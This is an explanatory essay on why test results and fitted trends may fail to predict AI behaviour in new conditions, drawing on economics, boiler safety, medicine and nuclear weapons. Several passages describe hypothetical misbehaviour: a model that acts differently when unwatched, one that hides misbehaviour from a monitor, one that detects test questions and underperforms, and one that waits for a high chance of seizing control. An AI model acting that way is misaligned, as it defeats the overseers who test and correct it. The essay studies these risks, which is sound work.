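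## Why might an explanation hold where a fitted trend fails?

Suppose a company wants a language model to approve payments and tests two candidates on 10,000 requests each. Half are legitimate and arrive through the office system, where a supervisor can see everything the model does. The other half are fraudulent and arrive by outside email, which nobody seems to monitor. Both models pay every legitimate request and refuse every fraudulent one, but model A's decisions depend on whether the request is legitimate, while model B's depend on whether someone is watching.

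| Request | In the tests? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, watched | Yes | Pays | Pays |
| Fraudulent, unwatched | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Legitimate, unwatched | No | Pays | Refuses |
| Fraudulent, watched | No | Refuses | Pays |

The models have identical test results, so no calculation based on those results can distinguish them. The rule of three puts each model's failure rate below about 3 in 10,000, which is correct for further requests of the kinds tested. But when a fraudster gets into the office system, model B pays every time. Someone who knew which cue each model responds to could have predicted the results in the bottom half of the table without any more tests.

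Testing the other two combinations would solve the problem in this example, because both cues are known. But a real request has many features that a model might respond to, and thirty yes-or-no features make more than a billion combinations. Whether the model is being watched is also hard to vary, because a test that nobody observes gives testers no results. They can only try to make the model treat a test as unobserved, which proved difficult in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

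The case for explanatory theory generalises this example:

1. In use, an AI system will enter untested regimes.
2. Different causes of behaviour can produce the same results in every available test.
3. Under the new conditions, those causes can produce different behaviour, some of it dangerous.
4. Test results, and trends fitted to them, therefore cannot show how the system will behave there.
5. An account of which cause is at work can show this, provided that the cause still operates in the same way under the new conditions.
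6. So a forecast for untested conditions needs such an account.

The payment example shows that this can happen, but not how often real systems resemble model B. The argument also holds only if researchers can find the right explanation and tell whether the cause will persist.

### Same score, different model

There is good evidence that models with equal test scores can work differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could produce many models that do equally well on held-back cases from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a more familiar problem, in which the training data reward the wrong cue. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Retraining on the same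 pictures would probably reproduce that mistake. When a process is underspecified, retraining may produce a model with a different mistake or none, and researchers can't tell which from the usual test score.

The team trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same pictures with the same code, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated pictures, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

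A larger classifier trained on far more pictures did much better on average, but its copies still differed, less than the smaller model's on pixelated pictures and more on low-contrast ones. The team found a similar pattern in ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies agreed closely on images from camera types in the training data and less closely on images from a type that was missing from it.

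These differences are in accuracy, and most are modest. They show that a developer who picks one of several equally good models also picks its behaviour elsewhere, more or less at random, but they don't show that any copy was dangerous.

D'Amour and colleagues also give an example in which the causal theory is exactly right and the forecast still fails. In a simple model of an epidemic, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. At first, infections grow at a daily rate of

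β − 1/D,

so early case counts reveal only this difference. If it is 0.2, then β could be 0.3 with D at 10 days, or β could be 0.7 with D at 2 days. Both fit the early data equally well. But in the first case about 30 per cent of the population are infectious at the peak, and in the second about 4.5 per cent. In the team's own simulation, two such fits gave peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

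A correct theory can forecast badly when the data don't determine its parameters, but researchers can use it to work out what else to measure. In an epidemic, they can follow some patients to see how long they stay infectious and put the answer into the formula. They couldn't do this with a curve fitted to the case counts, because it has no term for how long patients stay infectious.

As a remedy, the team recommends tests for the specific properties an application needs, and training methods that favour models with those properties. This is an empirical programme rather than a theory of neural networks, though somebody has to decide which properties matter.

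### Why training might pick the wrong solution

If many solutions fit the data, it matters which one training tends to find. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers need to understand how training data shape a network's internal structure, and how that structure determines the network's behaviour on new inputs. Most alignment methods change only the data, so developers influence behaviour indirectly, through a process they poorly understand.

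They also describe how training could settle on an unwanted solution even though the data favour the intended one. Their example comes from Bayesian inference, which weighs every possible setting of a network by how well it fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. Each solution gets a penalty of roughly

n × (average loss) + λ × ln n,

where n is the number of training examples and λ measures the solution's complexity. The solution with the lower penalty wins. Suppose that the intended behaviour has a loss 0.001 lower than a crude shortcut but a λ that is 50 higher. The shortcut wins as long as n/ln n is below 50/0.001, or 50,000, which means up to about 670,000 examples. With more data than that, the intended behaviour wins.

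Developers don't train networks by Bayesian inference, so this is a proof of concept. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which ordinary training moved from a simpler solution to a more complex one, which is broadly consistent with the formula. But the simpler solution generalised, while the complex one had memorised its training examples. A preference for simplicity can therefore help developers. It is dangerous only if the simple solution is a bad one, and developers can't tell from the formula when that is so.

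### The Lucas critique

Economics has a well-known example of a fitted relation that stopped holding when people tried to use it. In the 1970s, governments consulted models with hundreds of equations, fitted mostly to past correlations. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that such models could not forecast the effects of a new policy, because the correlations depended on how people had responded to the old one. Ragnar Frisch had made much the same argument in 1938.

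A simplified example uses the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that, in per cent,

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

Inflation lowers unemployment here only when it takes people by surprise. For years, inflation has varied between 0 and 4 per cent, and everyone has expected 2. An economist who knows nothing about expectations plots the data and finds an excellent fit:

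unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation.

Relying on this relationship, the government aims for 6 per cent inflation, hoping to bring unemployment down to 4 per cent. But people soon learn to expect 6 per cent inflation, so it no longer surprises them, and unemployment returns to 6 per cent. The 7 in the fitted equation had depended on people expecting 2 per cent inflation. More data from the old policy would only have made the economist more confident in the equation.

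To forecast the effects of a policy, a model therefore has to include whatever stays fixed when the policy changes, which in this example is how people react to surprises. The critique doesn't show what stays fixed in other cases, and a theorist can get this wrong too. If people change their expectations slowly, the crude fitted line may forecast better than a theory that assumes they adjust at once, at least for a year or two.

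AI developers can make their own measurements unreliable in the same way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, suggests monitoring a model during training but perhaps not rewarding it for satisfying the monitor. Such a reward could lead the model to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. A drop in alarms, which meant less misbehaviour before the reward was introduced, might then just mean better concealment, and extending the old trend would not reveal the difference.

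### When a causal result carries over

Judea Pearl, who criticised both of Breiman's cultures for merely describing data, has studied how to apply experimental results in new settings. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain that most writing on the subject lists threats, or things that might go wrong. They wanted "licenses to transport", assumptions that would justify the transfer if true. They remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because explicit assumptions invite criticism.

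Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, give a method for deciding whether a result from one setting carries over to another. They describe this as deciding whether what the settings have in common overrides their differences. The researcher draws a diagram of what causes what, marks every place where the two settings might differ, and assumes that everything unmarked works the same way in both. Mathematical rules then show whether the result carries over and which measurements from each setting that would require. Researchers can do this before collecting any data.

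In the simplest case, the settings differ only in their mix of cases, and the researcher can reweight:

effect in use = sum over types of case of (effect on that type in tests × share of that type in use).

Suppose a developer instructs a payment model to check with a person before it pays. In tests, this prevents 2 errors per 100 short tasks and 10 per 100 long ones. If 90 per cent of the test tasks were short, the instruction prevented an average of 2.8 errors per 100 tasks. If only 40 per cent of tasks are short in actual use, the developer should expect it to prevent 6.8. The developer can calculate this without knowing why the instruction works better on long tasks, but the estimate depends on task length being the only relevant difference between the tests and actual use.

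The sum is missing a term if the tests included no long tasks. It is also wrong if the person checking in use is tired and approves everything, because the instruction then has a different effect on tasks of the same length. Some differences between settings prevent any transfer. These rules show which causal knowledge a claim such as "it passed our tests, so it will be safe in use" depends on, but they don't give developers that knowledge, because the assumptions in the diagram cannot come from passive observation alone.

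### Agents that cope with change

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked whether a neural network could generalise just by exploiting regularities that nobody has expressed in causal terms. They define an agent's *regret* as the gap between its average score and the best possible average score. They prove that an agent whose regret stays small under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, and that the model is more accurate when the regret is smaller.

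The proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose that an agent scores a point for guessing whether a hidden switch is on, and that the switch is on 30 per cent of the time. The agent guesses "off". Now somebody forces the switch on in a random fraction q of cases and tells the agent what q is. A perfect agent changes its guess when the switch is on half of the time:

q + 0.3 × (1 − q) = 0.5, so q = 2/7.

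An observer who sees the guess change at 2/7 can infer the 30 per cent without seeing the switch. Richens and Everitt use combinations of changes to do this for all the variables that affect the agent's score, and to work out which variables cause which. In their own example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

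The theorem concerns what an agent must know about its environment, not what researchers must know about the agent, so it doesn't show that safety researchers need a causal theory of AI systems. One could treat a researcher as an agent and the AI system as the researcher's environment. But the theorem requires good decisions under changes to every variable in the environment, and researchers usually need to be right about only one release. The proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as classifying an image, and so excludes decisions such as making a payment. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend further.

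The result also has mixed implications for safety. An agent can use the same causal model to pursue any goal, so coping well with new conditions is no evidence that its goals are the intended ones. Richens and Everitt hope people will be able to extract readable causal models from capable agents, and they have done so in small simulations. But their method involves observing the agent's decisions under all the relevant changes, which developers can't do for untested conditions.

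### The attempt that nobody can rehearse

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw a more drastic conclusion from the gap between tests and use. They argue that developers have to work out their safety methods on AI systems too weak to overpower the people who control them, where a method can fail without doing permanent damage. But the methods also have to work on systems strong enough to take over. No amount of testing on weaker systems reproduces those conditions, and if the first attempt to control a stronger system fails, developers may not get another.

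A space probe is a milder example. Engineers can test it thoroughly on the ground. They can't bring it back for repairs if conditions in space differ from those in the tests, but they have good theories of what space is like.

People who reject the argument often reply that smaller failures with the same cause will come first, and that developers will notice, understand and fix them before the stakes become so high. In particular, they argue that a system that works against its developers must at some point have learned that doing so benefits it, and that the developers could catch it then. This is a reasonable expectation for many failures, and most engineering works this way. But developers would have to understand the cause, because a superficial fix may remove the small failures while leaving it in place.

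Some failures would give no such warning. Suppose that a model would try to seize control only if its chance of success were above 90 per cent, and that this chance rises smoothly over four generations, from 30 per cent to 60, 85 and then 95. The first attempt would come in the fourth generation. Someone who fitted a trend to the number of attempts in the first three would predict none in the fourth, while someone who knew the rule and tracked the chance of success would expect one. However, the example assumes a remarkably patient and consistent model. A more erratic one would probably make a clumsy attempt early, and developers would learn from it.

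The single-attempt argument favours explanation less clearly than it may seem to, because a theory of how such a system behaves would also get its first full test when failure is irreversible. Yudkowsky and Soares want developers to stop before making that attempt, and don't claim that a little more theory would make it safe.

### What a test result means

Some critics of testing argue that nothing about a model's safety can be concluded from a test result alone. Two deliberately unrealistic examples illustrate this, both involving a developer who tests whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. A model that answers every question expertly could be a lookup table containing only the answers to those questions, in which case it has no dangerous ability. A model that fails every question could contain a component that recognises test questions and sends them to a harmless substitute,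 while its full abilities remain available for everything else.

We know that current models aren't lookup tables because they give sensible answers to new questions. But that is also a test result, and we still have to assume that it extends to the next set of questions. A model that performs well after moving from one set of conditions to a second may not do as well in a third. On this view, two people who draw opposite conclusions from the same safety evaluation often disagree about assumptions that neither has stated.

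The two models show that test results support a claim about safety only in combination with some assumption about the system. It would be too strong to say that the results mean nothing, since the same reasoning would apply to every experiment in science. Nobody can prove from past meals alone that bread will nourish people tomorrow. Some assumptions are weak and well supported, such as that a model will treat a reworded question much as it treated the original. The assumption that a model with real power will behave as it did in a simulation is far stronger. An advocate of testing can accept all of this and ask whether the assumptions behind an explanation are any more secure.

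### Explanations go wrong outside their range too

Newton's theory of gravity is the standard example. It explained the planets' orbits as the effect of a single force, and by the mid-nineteenth century it had been very successful. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers used the theory to work out where an unseen planet must be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury's closest point to the Sun was also shifting by about 43 arcseconds per century more than the theory predicted, roughly an eightieth of a degree. Astronomers again looked for a hidden planet, but there wasn't one. The Sun's gravity is stronger at Mercury than at any other planet, and there Newton's theory is slightly wrong. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the difference in 1915.

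Astronomers had confirmed Newton's theory only where they could check it, just as developers confirm a fitted trend only within the range of their data. Nothing in the theory indicated where it would fail. An account of how a network represents honesty could also fail without warning if researchers developed it on weak models and then applied it to strong ones. Defenders of explanation can fairly point out that Newton's error was tiny and that his theory had worked across an enormous range of distances and masses, but no theory of neural networks has a comparable record.

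Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, has warned against trusting current trends because AI systems sometimes change abruptly as they grow. But he argues that empirical findings often survive such changes. For example, in 2013 researchers discovered adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that cause a network to make absurd mistakes. Networks have changed a great deal since then, yet the problem appears to affect all of them, and the best partial remedy is still to train on such examples. Around 2016, researchers found that pre-training reduced the number of examples a network needs to learn a new task. That finding also continued to hold, to the point where language models can learn a task from a few examples in a prompt.

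His best example comes from biology. In the mid-twentieth century, a group of researchers chose to study viruses that infect bacteria, and some colleagues doubted that anything so simple could teach them much about complex organisms. But the work helped found molecular biology, and much of what researchers learned from single-celled bacteria also applied to humans, who have about 30 trillion cells each.

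This is strong evidence against the view that findings from small systems are worthless for large ones. It is weaker evidence against the need for explanation, as Steinhardt partly acknowledges. He thinks findings generalise because some mechanism makes them do so, even if the mechanism becomes obvious only in hindsight, and that people have to think about which generalisation is right. The biologists could also check their findings against humans. Someone who had studied only bacteria and never seen an animal might have concluded that intelligent creatures reproduce by splitting in two. Steinhardt concedes that measurement would fail against a deceptive system much cleverer than its testers. He wants to use experiments, including better tools for looking inside networks, to avoid building one.

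### The assumption of approximate continuity

Anyone who expects lessons from present systems to carry over to future ones needs some reason to think that the next system won't be too different. Shah and colleagues explicitly assume *approximate continuity*, which means that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly, without large jumps, relative to computing power, research effort and data. If that is right, developers can test their safety methods at each step, find the assumptions that fail as systems improve, and prepare only for the next few steps.

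The assumption does not limit how fast progress might be in calendar time. If AI systems took over AI research, research effort could rise very quickly, and capabilities with it, and progress would still count as continuous. Shah and colleagues therefore expect that AI systems would also have to do much of the safety work for it to keep pace.

They give four grounds for the assumption:

- **History.** A survey of past technologies found several leaps equal to more than a century of earlier progress, but they were rare. Large research efforts split into many smaller problems, so a breakthrough on one of them seldom transforms the whole.
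- **Broad measures.** One study predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, using a twentieth of the computation. Another, less reassuringly, had errors of up to 20 points when it extrapolated over a tenfold increase.
- **Narrow tasks.** Sudden improvements do happen, but the team found only a few in which a model went from chance to above 90 per cent. Its two examples are GPT-3 on arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, and both involved about a tenfold increase in computation or more.
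- **Arguments for a future jump.** The team considered specific proposals for how one might occur and found them unconvincing. It took most seriously the idea of a threshold, such as a level of coherent reasoning that unlocks many abilities at once.

Shah and colleagues can accept some surprises if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. A model should not go from hopeless to reliable at a task in one step, because the dangers that worry them involve complicated plans, which require reliable performance. Surprises should be rare enough for developers to deal with them with reasonable effort. They should also be confined to narrow skills, since a model that suddenly excels at one skill will probably still be held back by its weakness at others.

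Shah and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their argument. A new paradigm in AI could invalidate the historical comparison. Someone outside the company could find a much better way to use a model that is already public, giving users abilities that nobody had tested for safety. Some apparent jumps disappear under a smoother measure, but researchers often chose that measure after seeing the jump. Shah and colleagues also advise caution because no theory rules out jumps. They do agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that if developers went in one step from current chatbots to a system that could replace all human work, they would very probably have missed some major problem.

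On the evidence up to early 2025, it is reasonable to expect capabilities to change gradually. But safety also depends on what a system does with its capabilities, and that can change much more abruptly. In the insecure-code experiment, training GPT-4o on a few thousand examples changed its behaviour on unrelated subjects. The opportunities people give a system may also change suddenly, such as when a company connects it to a bank account. Gradual change in capabilities is valuable because it makes developers likely to see a dangerous ability coming, but they can't infer from it which model will have that ability.

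### What would change their minds?

Part of the disagreement is about observable facts. Someone who relies on continuity should have doubts if a broad range of abilities went from near chance to reliable between two models that differed only slightly in computation. By Shah and colleagues' standard, that surprise would be both too large and too general. Such a person should also have doubts if a serious failure appeared in use and a proper search found no milder form of it in earlier models. One such case could be bad luck, but several would mean that small failures don't reliably come first.

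The case for relying on empirical prediction alone would also be weaker if the results on random seeds applied to behavior as well as accuracy. A developer could check by training several copies of a model that differ only in their random seed and do equally well on every safety test, then giving each copy more autonomy in a sealed environment. If some behaved well and others badly, it would be largely a matter of luck whether a model that passed the tests went on to behave well.

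Those who think explanation is necessary should become less confident if forecasts made without it kept coming true after real changes in conditions. Forecasters would have to publish these in advance, and they would have to concern behaviour, such as how often a model deceives its users once it has new tools or a new kind of training. It would also count against the view if safety fixes developed on weak models kept working on much stronger ones without anyone knowing why. And if researchers with a detailed account of a model's internal workings predicted its behaviour in new conditions no better than people extrapolating a trend, the account would not provide what its supporters want from it.

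None of these observations would settle the argument about a single attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares can correctly reply to any run of successes that the systems were still too weak to take over. Their opponents can reply that, on this standard, no evidence gathered in advance could count in favour of going ahead. Evidence from weaker systems can still affect how much people expect the decisive case to differ from earlier ones. If behaviour stayed predictable each time developers gave systems more ability and more freedom, it would be harder to believe that the next increase would break the pattern. But the model that waits for a 90 per cent chance of success would produce the same record, and ruling it out would require evidence of what it was waiting for.

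## Have other technologies been made safe without a theory?

People on both sides of this argument cite the steam engine. LeCun cited it as something engineers built before anyone had the theory. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk on the mathematics of how neural networks learn, points out that the engine's boilers often exploded. After a boiler exploded on a steamboat at Norwich in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and boilers made of wrought iron instead of cast iron. Hoogland compares these measures with today's AI guardrails and tests for dangerous capabilities. He adds that a deeper understanding came only decades later, with thermodynamics, and suggests that AI may need a theory too.

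The events happened much as he describes. It is less clear that thermodynamics is what stopped the explosions.

### From Norwich to inspection

Members of Parliament disagreed about the cause. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, one blamed a boiler made of cast iron mixed with other metals, while two others blamed misuse of the safety valve. The committee faulted both the boiler's construction and a man who had persisted in loading the valve. A bill in July would have required passenger steamboats to have wrought-iron boilers, safety valves and an engineer's certificate, but Hansard shows that the Commons postponed it for three months, a customary way of dropping a bill. According to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, the committee's proposal for inspections failed because the government had no engineers to carry them out.

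In the same year, Philadelphia's city council appointed its own panel. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* reports that the panel reached no definite conclusion on why boilers exploded, but recommended testing them and fitting two safety valves, one locked to prevent tampering. So sensible precautions were available without a theory, but for decades hardly anyone had to take them.

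Recorded deaths from boiler explosions in Britain rose from 77 in the 1830s to 209 in the 1840s and 710 in the 1860s. Better records and the spread of steam power account for some of this rise, but Bartrip found that between about 1840 and 1869 deaths grew faster than the horsepower of stationary engines. The physics of heat advanced greatly in the same period. Sadi Carnot had analysed the ideal heat engine in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson stated the main laws of thermodynamics around 1850. But these laws are mostly useful for calculating how much work an engine can get out of a given amount of heat, and engineers could not use them to predict when a rusting plate would give way. Researchers began to develop a theory of how cracks spread through solids only in the 1920s. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022) describes progress on pressure vessels as largely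 empirical for many decades, with designers and operators learning from accidents.

They often learned about causes, though. Edward Marten, the chief engineer of a boiler inspection company, collected reports of 1,046 explosions in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*. He could assign a cause to 649 of them. Worn or corroded plates accounted for 145, excess pressure for 137 (often because someone had wedged or overweighted the valve), faulty construction for 125, collapsed internal tubes for 119, and low water or a build-up of scale for 114. The remaining nine had outside causes such as lightning. Marten looked for the place where the metal had first torn, because everything after that was an effect of the explosion. He also had to argue against bad theories. As late as 1866, a jury blamed an explosion on steam splitting into gases, when the real cause seems to have been a manhole that weakened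 the shell.

He was wary of pressure tests. Old boilers that inspectors knew were dangerously corroded had withstood water at double their working pressure, and he thought the test was too different from working conditions. He preferred frequent inspections of every part, inside and out. People who want to look inside neural networks could claim him as a predecessor, but his inspectors already knew how to recognize the rust they were looking for.

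The best figures come from American river steamboats. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated the rate of explosions and deaths for every mile that a passenger or crew member travelled. Averaging their yearly rates over three periods gives:

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 | 238 |
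| 1848–52 | 8 | 105 |
| 1853–60 | 2.3 | 28 |

The explosion rate had therefore fallen by about four-fifths before Congress passed an effective law. Langlois and colleagues credit many small improvements by craftsmen, and perhaps closer supervision by owners. One was the "doctor" pump, which kept supplying the boiler with water when the boat docked. Earlier pumps ran off the main shaft and stopped at the dock, so the water level fell and the fire overheated bare metal. Engineers knew from experience that low water went with explosions, and the new pump solved the problem even though most of them were wrong about the reason.

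Congress passed its first law in 1838, but it gave inspectors no criteria to apply, and their only income was the $5 fee that a boat's owners paid for each inspection. Langlois and colleagues could detect no effect from this law. The second law, in 1852, required a yearly test with water at one and a half times the working pressure and let inspectors license engineers. The explosion rate was less than a quarter of what the earlier trend implied in 1853, and a little under three-fifths in 1860. The law probably helped, especially at first, but the comparison relies on extending a fitted trend, and other things were changing too. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, counts the Evans safety guard, a device introduced after the 1852 act, as a failure of "scientific technology".

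Research also helped make boilers safer. Between 1831 and 1836, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used government money to study boilers, and blew some up in a quarry. Its experiments showed that water did not split into explosive gases inside a boiler, and that injecting water into very hot steam lowered the pressure instead of raising it. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this work may have done more for safety than the regulations did. That is hard to confirm, because the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and confusion about the causes persisted until a government study publicised the results in 1849. These were findings about particular mechanisms, made well before anyone had stated the laws of thermodynamics.

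Nancy Leveson, who studies software safety, gives theory a larger role. In an essay reprinted in the IEEE *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), she argues that early safety valves and fusible plugs worked less well than hoped because engineers did not fully understand what happened inside a boiler. She also says that designers misjudged the people who would use their engines, which seems at least as important. Bartrip mentions users who put bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure, and a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

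Leveson also compares deaths from boiler explosions in 1905, which numbered 14 in Britain and 383 in the United States. The United States had about twice as many people, and may have had many more boilers, but engineers in both countries had access to the same physics. Leveson's explanation, that Britain had enforced high standards earlier, is likelier than a difference in theory. Private organizations did much of the inspecting. Steam users in Manchester founded an association in 1855 to examine its members' boilers, and insurers soon competed with it. Inspection was slow to have an effect. Explosions still killed 617 people between 1864 and 1874, according to the archive of the Manchester Steam Users' Association.

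Boilers became much safer without a general theory, but inspectors still needed some explanations. They had to know that corrosion weakens a plate and that a weighted-down safety valve does not open, though they did not need to know what heat is.

### Medicines that nobody could explain

Medicine comes closer to safety without any explanation. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't show until 1971 that the drug blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Surgeons have operated on patients under ether and later anaesthetics since 1846, and researchers still disagree about exactly how these drugs make people unconscious. An anaesthetist who watches a patient's breathing can notice many mistakes within minutes and adjust the dose in time to correct them.

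Most treatments don't give such quick feedback. Patients recover or die for many reasons, and a doctor who gives a new drug can't see what would have happened without it. A controlled trial solves this problem by assigning patients to treatments at random, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance, including differences in causes nobody has thought of. In a British trial published in 1948, 4 of 55 tuberculosis patients who received streptomycin died within six months, compared with 14 of 52 who had only bed rest. Such a trial directly measures the effect of an intervention, which is the second rung of Pearl's ladder, whether or not anyone knows how the drug works.

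But the result applies to patients like those in the trial, over the period it lasted. Around 1980, American researchers linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. After public warnings, reported American cases fell from 555 in the peak year to no more than 36 a year from 1987 onwards. This is an impressive success for experience, since the mechanism is still unclear, but the link was found only after aspirin had been on sale for eighty years.

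### A convincing mechanism that raised the death rate

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the standard warning against trusting an explanation too early. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those with many are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed them to prevent sudden death. Some thought it would be unethical to give patients a placebo.

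The trial first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5 per cent). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs had suppressed the extra beats, as expected from the theory, but the patients taking them died more often. A common explanation is that the drugs slow electrical signals in the heart, which can set off more dangerous rhythms in damaged muscle.

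Someone who favours theory can fairly say that this theory was poor. It treated the extra beats as a cause of death when the evidence showed only that the two went together, a mistake that Pearl's distinction between seeing and intervening should prevent. But the doctors who believed it were experts who did not think the mechanism was poor, and only a trial that counted deaths showed that it was wrong. AI developers could make the same mistake if they found an internal pattern that accompanies deception, trained it away, and took its disappearance as proof of honesty.

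Cases like these are partly why Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that doctors should insist on explainable AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he argues that medicine often relies on treatments whose workings are unknown, and that its theories of disease are often incomplete or wrong. In such a field, he thinks, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and verify its accuracy. A hospital that rejected an accurate diagnostic system for a less accurate one it could explain might harm patients for the sake of a false sense of understanding.

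An accurate model can still be unsafe to use, as a case from the 1990s shows. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, made up of readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they did well. Sending them home would have been dangerous. The researchers had a more accurate neural network, but decided not to use it on patients because they couldn't tell whether it had learned the same pattern or others like it.

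London's position is consistent with this case, because predicting deaths under existing care does not show that a system can safely decide who gets that care. A trial of the system's decisions would have exposed the problem, but it would have put patients at risk to find something a doctor could see by reading one rule. London's argument is strong for a well-defined, unchanging task such as reading a scan, where doctors can check the answers. He does not claim that it covers a general-purpose agent whose tasks keep changing.

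### Calculating what nobody could test

People have relied on theory most heavily for nuclear weapons, because some of the questions could not be left to trial and error. In 1942, physicists working towards the first atomic bomb worried that its heat might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air. No small experiment could reproduce those temperatures, and a failure at full scale would have destroyed life on Earth. They calculated, correctly, that the air would lose heat faster than the reaction could produce it. This is the clearest example of the single-attempt argument, which holds that theory is needed when a failure would leave no chance to try again.

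Twelve years later, a similar kind of calculation was badly wrong. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. About 40 per cent of the lithium in its fuel was lithium-6, which produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, when it absorbs a neutron (n):

⁶Li + n → ³H + ⁴He.

Nearly all the rest was lithium-7, which the designers had treated as almost inert. But when a fast enough neutron hits lithium-7, it also produces tritium, and a neutron is left over:

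⁷Li + n → ³H + ⁴He + n.

The additional tritium fuelled more fusion, which released more fast neutrons, and these split more of the uranium around the fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone, and one of its 23 crew died that September. The planners relied on distance to keep a mistake harmless, but they had calculated that distance using a yield that was too low. Five weeks later, another bomb in the same series yielded about a tenth of the megaton its designers expected.

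In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord compares the error over lithium with the calculation about the atmosphere. The physicists who ruled out igniting the air and the designers of Castle Bravo were all among the best in the world, but neither group could have found an omission by rechecking its own calculations. Castle Bravo shows how people using a good theory with one missing term can be confident in a wrong answer. It doesn't show that the earlier calculation was weak, because the atmospheric question was whether a reaction could sustain itself, which did not require an accurate forecast of a yield.

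The United States has used theory and experience together to assess its nuclear weapons since September 1992, when it carried out its last explosive nuclear test. By the official count, it had conducted 1,054. Scientists now take ageing warheads apart, run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and simulate complete weapons on computers, using the old test data to check the simulations. Every year, the directors of the weapons laboratories report on whether the stockpile is safe and reliable and whether they need a new test.

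One of their methods compares a margin with an uncertainty. Suppose the first stage of a weapon has to release at least 5 units of energy to set off the second, the simulation predicts 8, and the scientists could be wrong by 2. The margin is 3, and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 1.5. A ratio well above 1 supports confidence in the weapon, and a ratio close to 1 means the scientists should do more work or change the design. The calculation is only as good as the estimate of uncertainty, and an estimate for Castle Bravo would presumably have left out lithium-7 as well.

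Theory can support safety claims about nuclear weapons that tests alone could never establish. American rules require that if the explosive in a warhead goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear yield above that of four pounds of TNT is no more than one in a million. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence through trials alone would take about three million detonations without a failure. The weapons laboratories rely instead on established physics, a limited number of experiments, and designs that stay close to ones they have already tested. However, nobody has checked their conclusions by exploding one of the weapons since 1992, so the programme's long record without a known failure is weaker evidence for this approach than it seems.

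### When is experience enough?

Engineers could learn from boilers because explosions were frequent and each did limited damage. The worst ones on land killed a few dozen people, and industry carried on. Ordinary failures of AI systems are also frequent and limited. A chatbot gives a great many answers, most of its bad ones do little harm, and developers can collect and study them. Learning this way becomes harder as a system gets more access. An agent that controls payments or critical infrastructure could do serious damage the first time it fails, and there would be few earlier cases to learn from. Even where engineers can learn from failures, many people can die in the process. Leveson cites an official estimate that steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848.

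A boiler explosion was also obvious, although people argued about its cause. Researchers detected the extra deaths from the heart drugs only by comparing two groups, because heart patients often die suddenly anyway. AI has both obvious and hidden failures. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but if a model gives slightly worse advice to millions of people, nobody may notice without a trial or an audit designed to find it. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of testing, its failures are hardest to see before release, when they would be easiest to fix.

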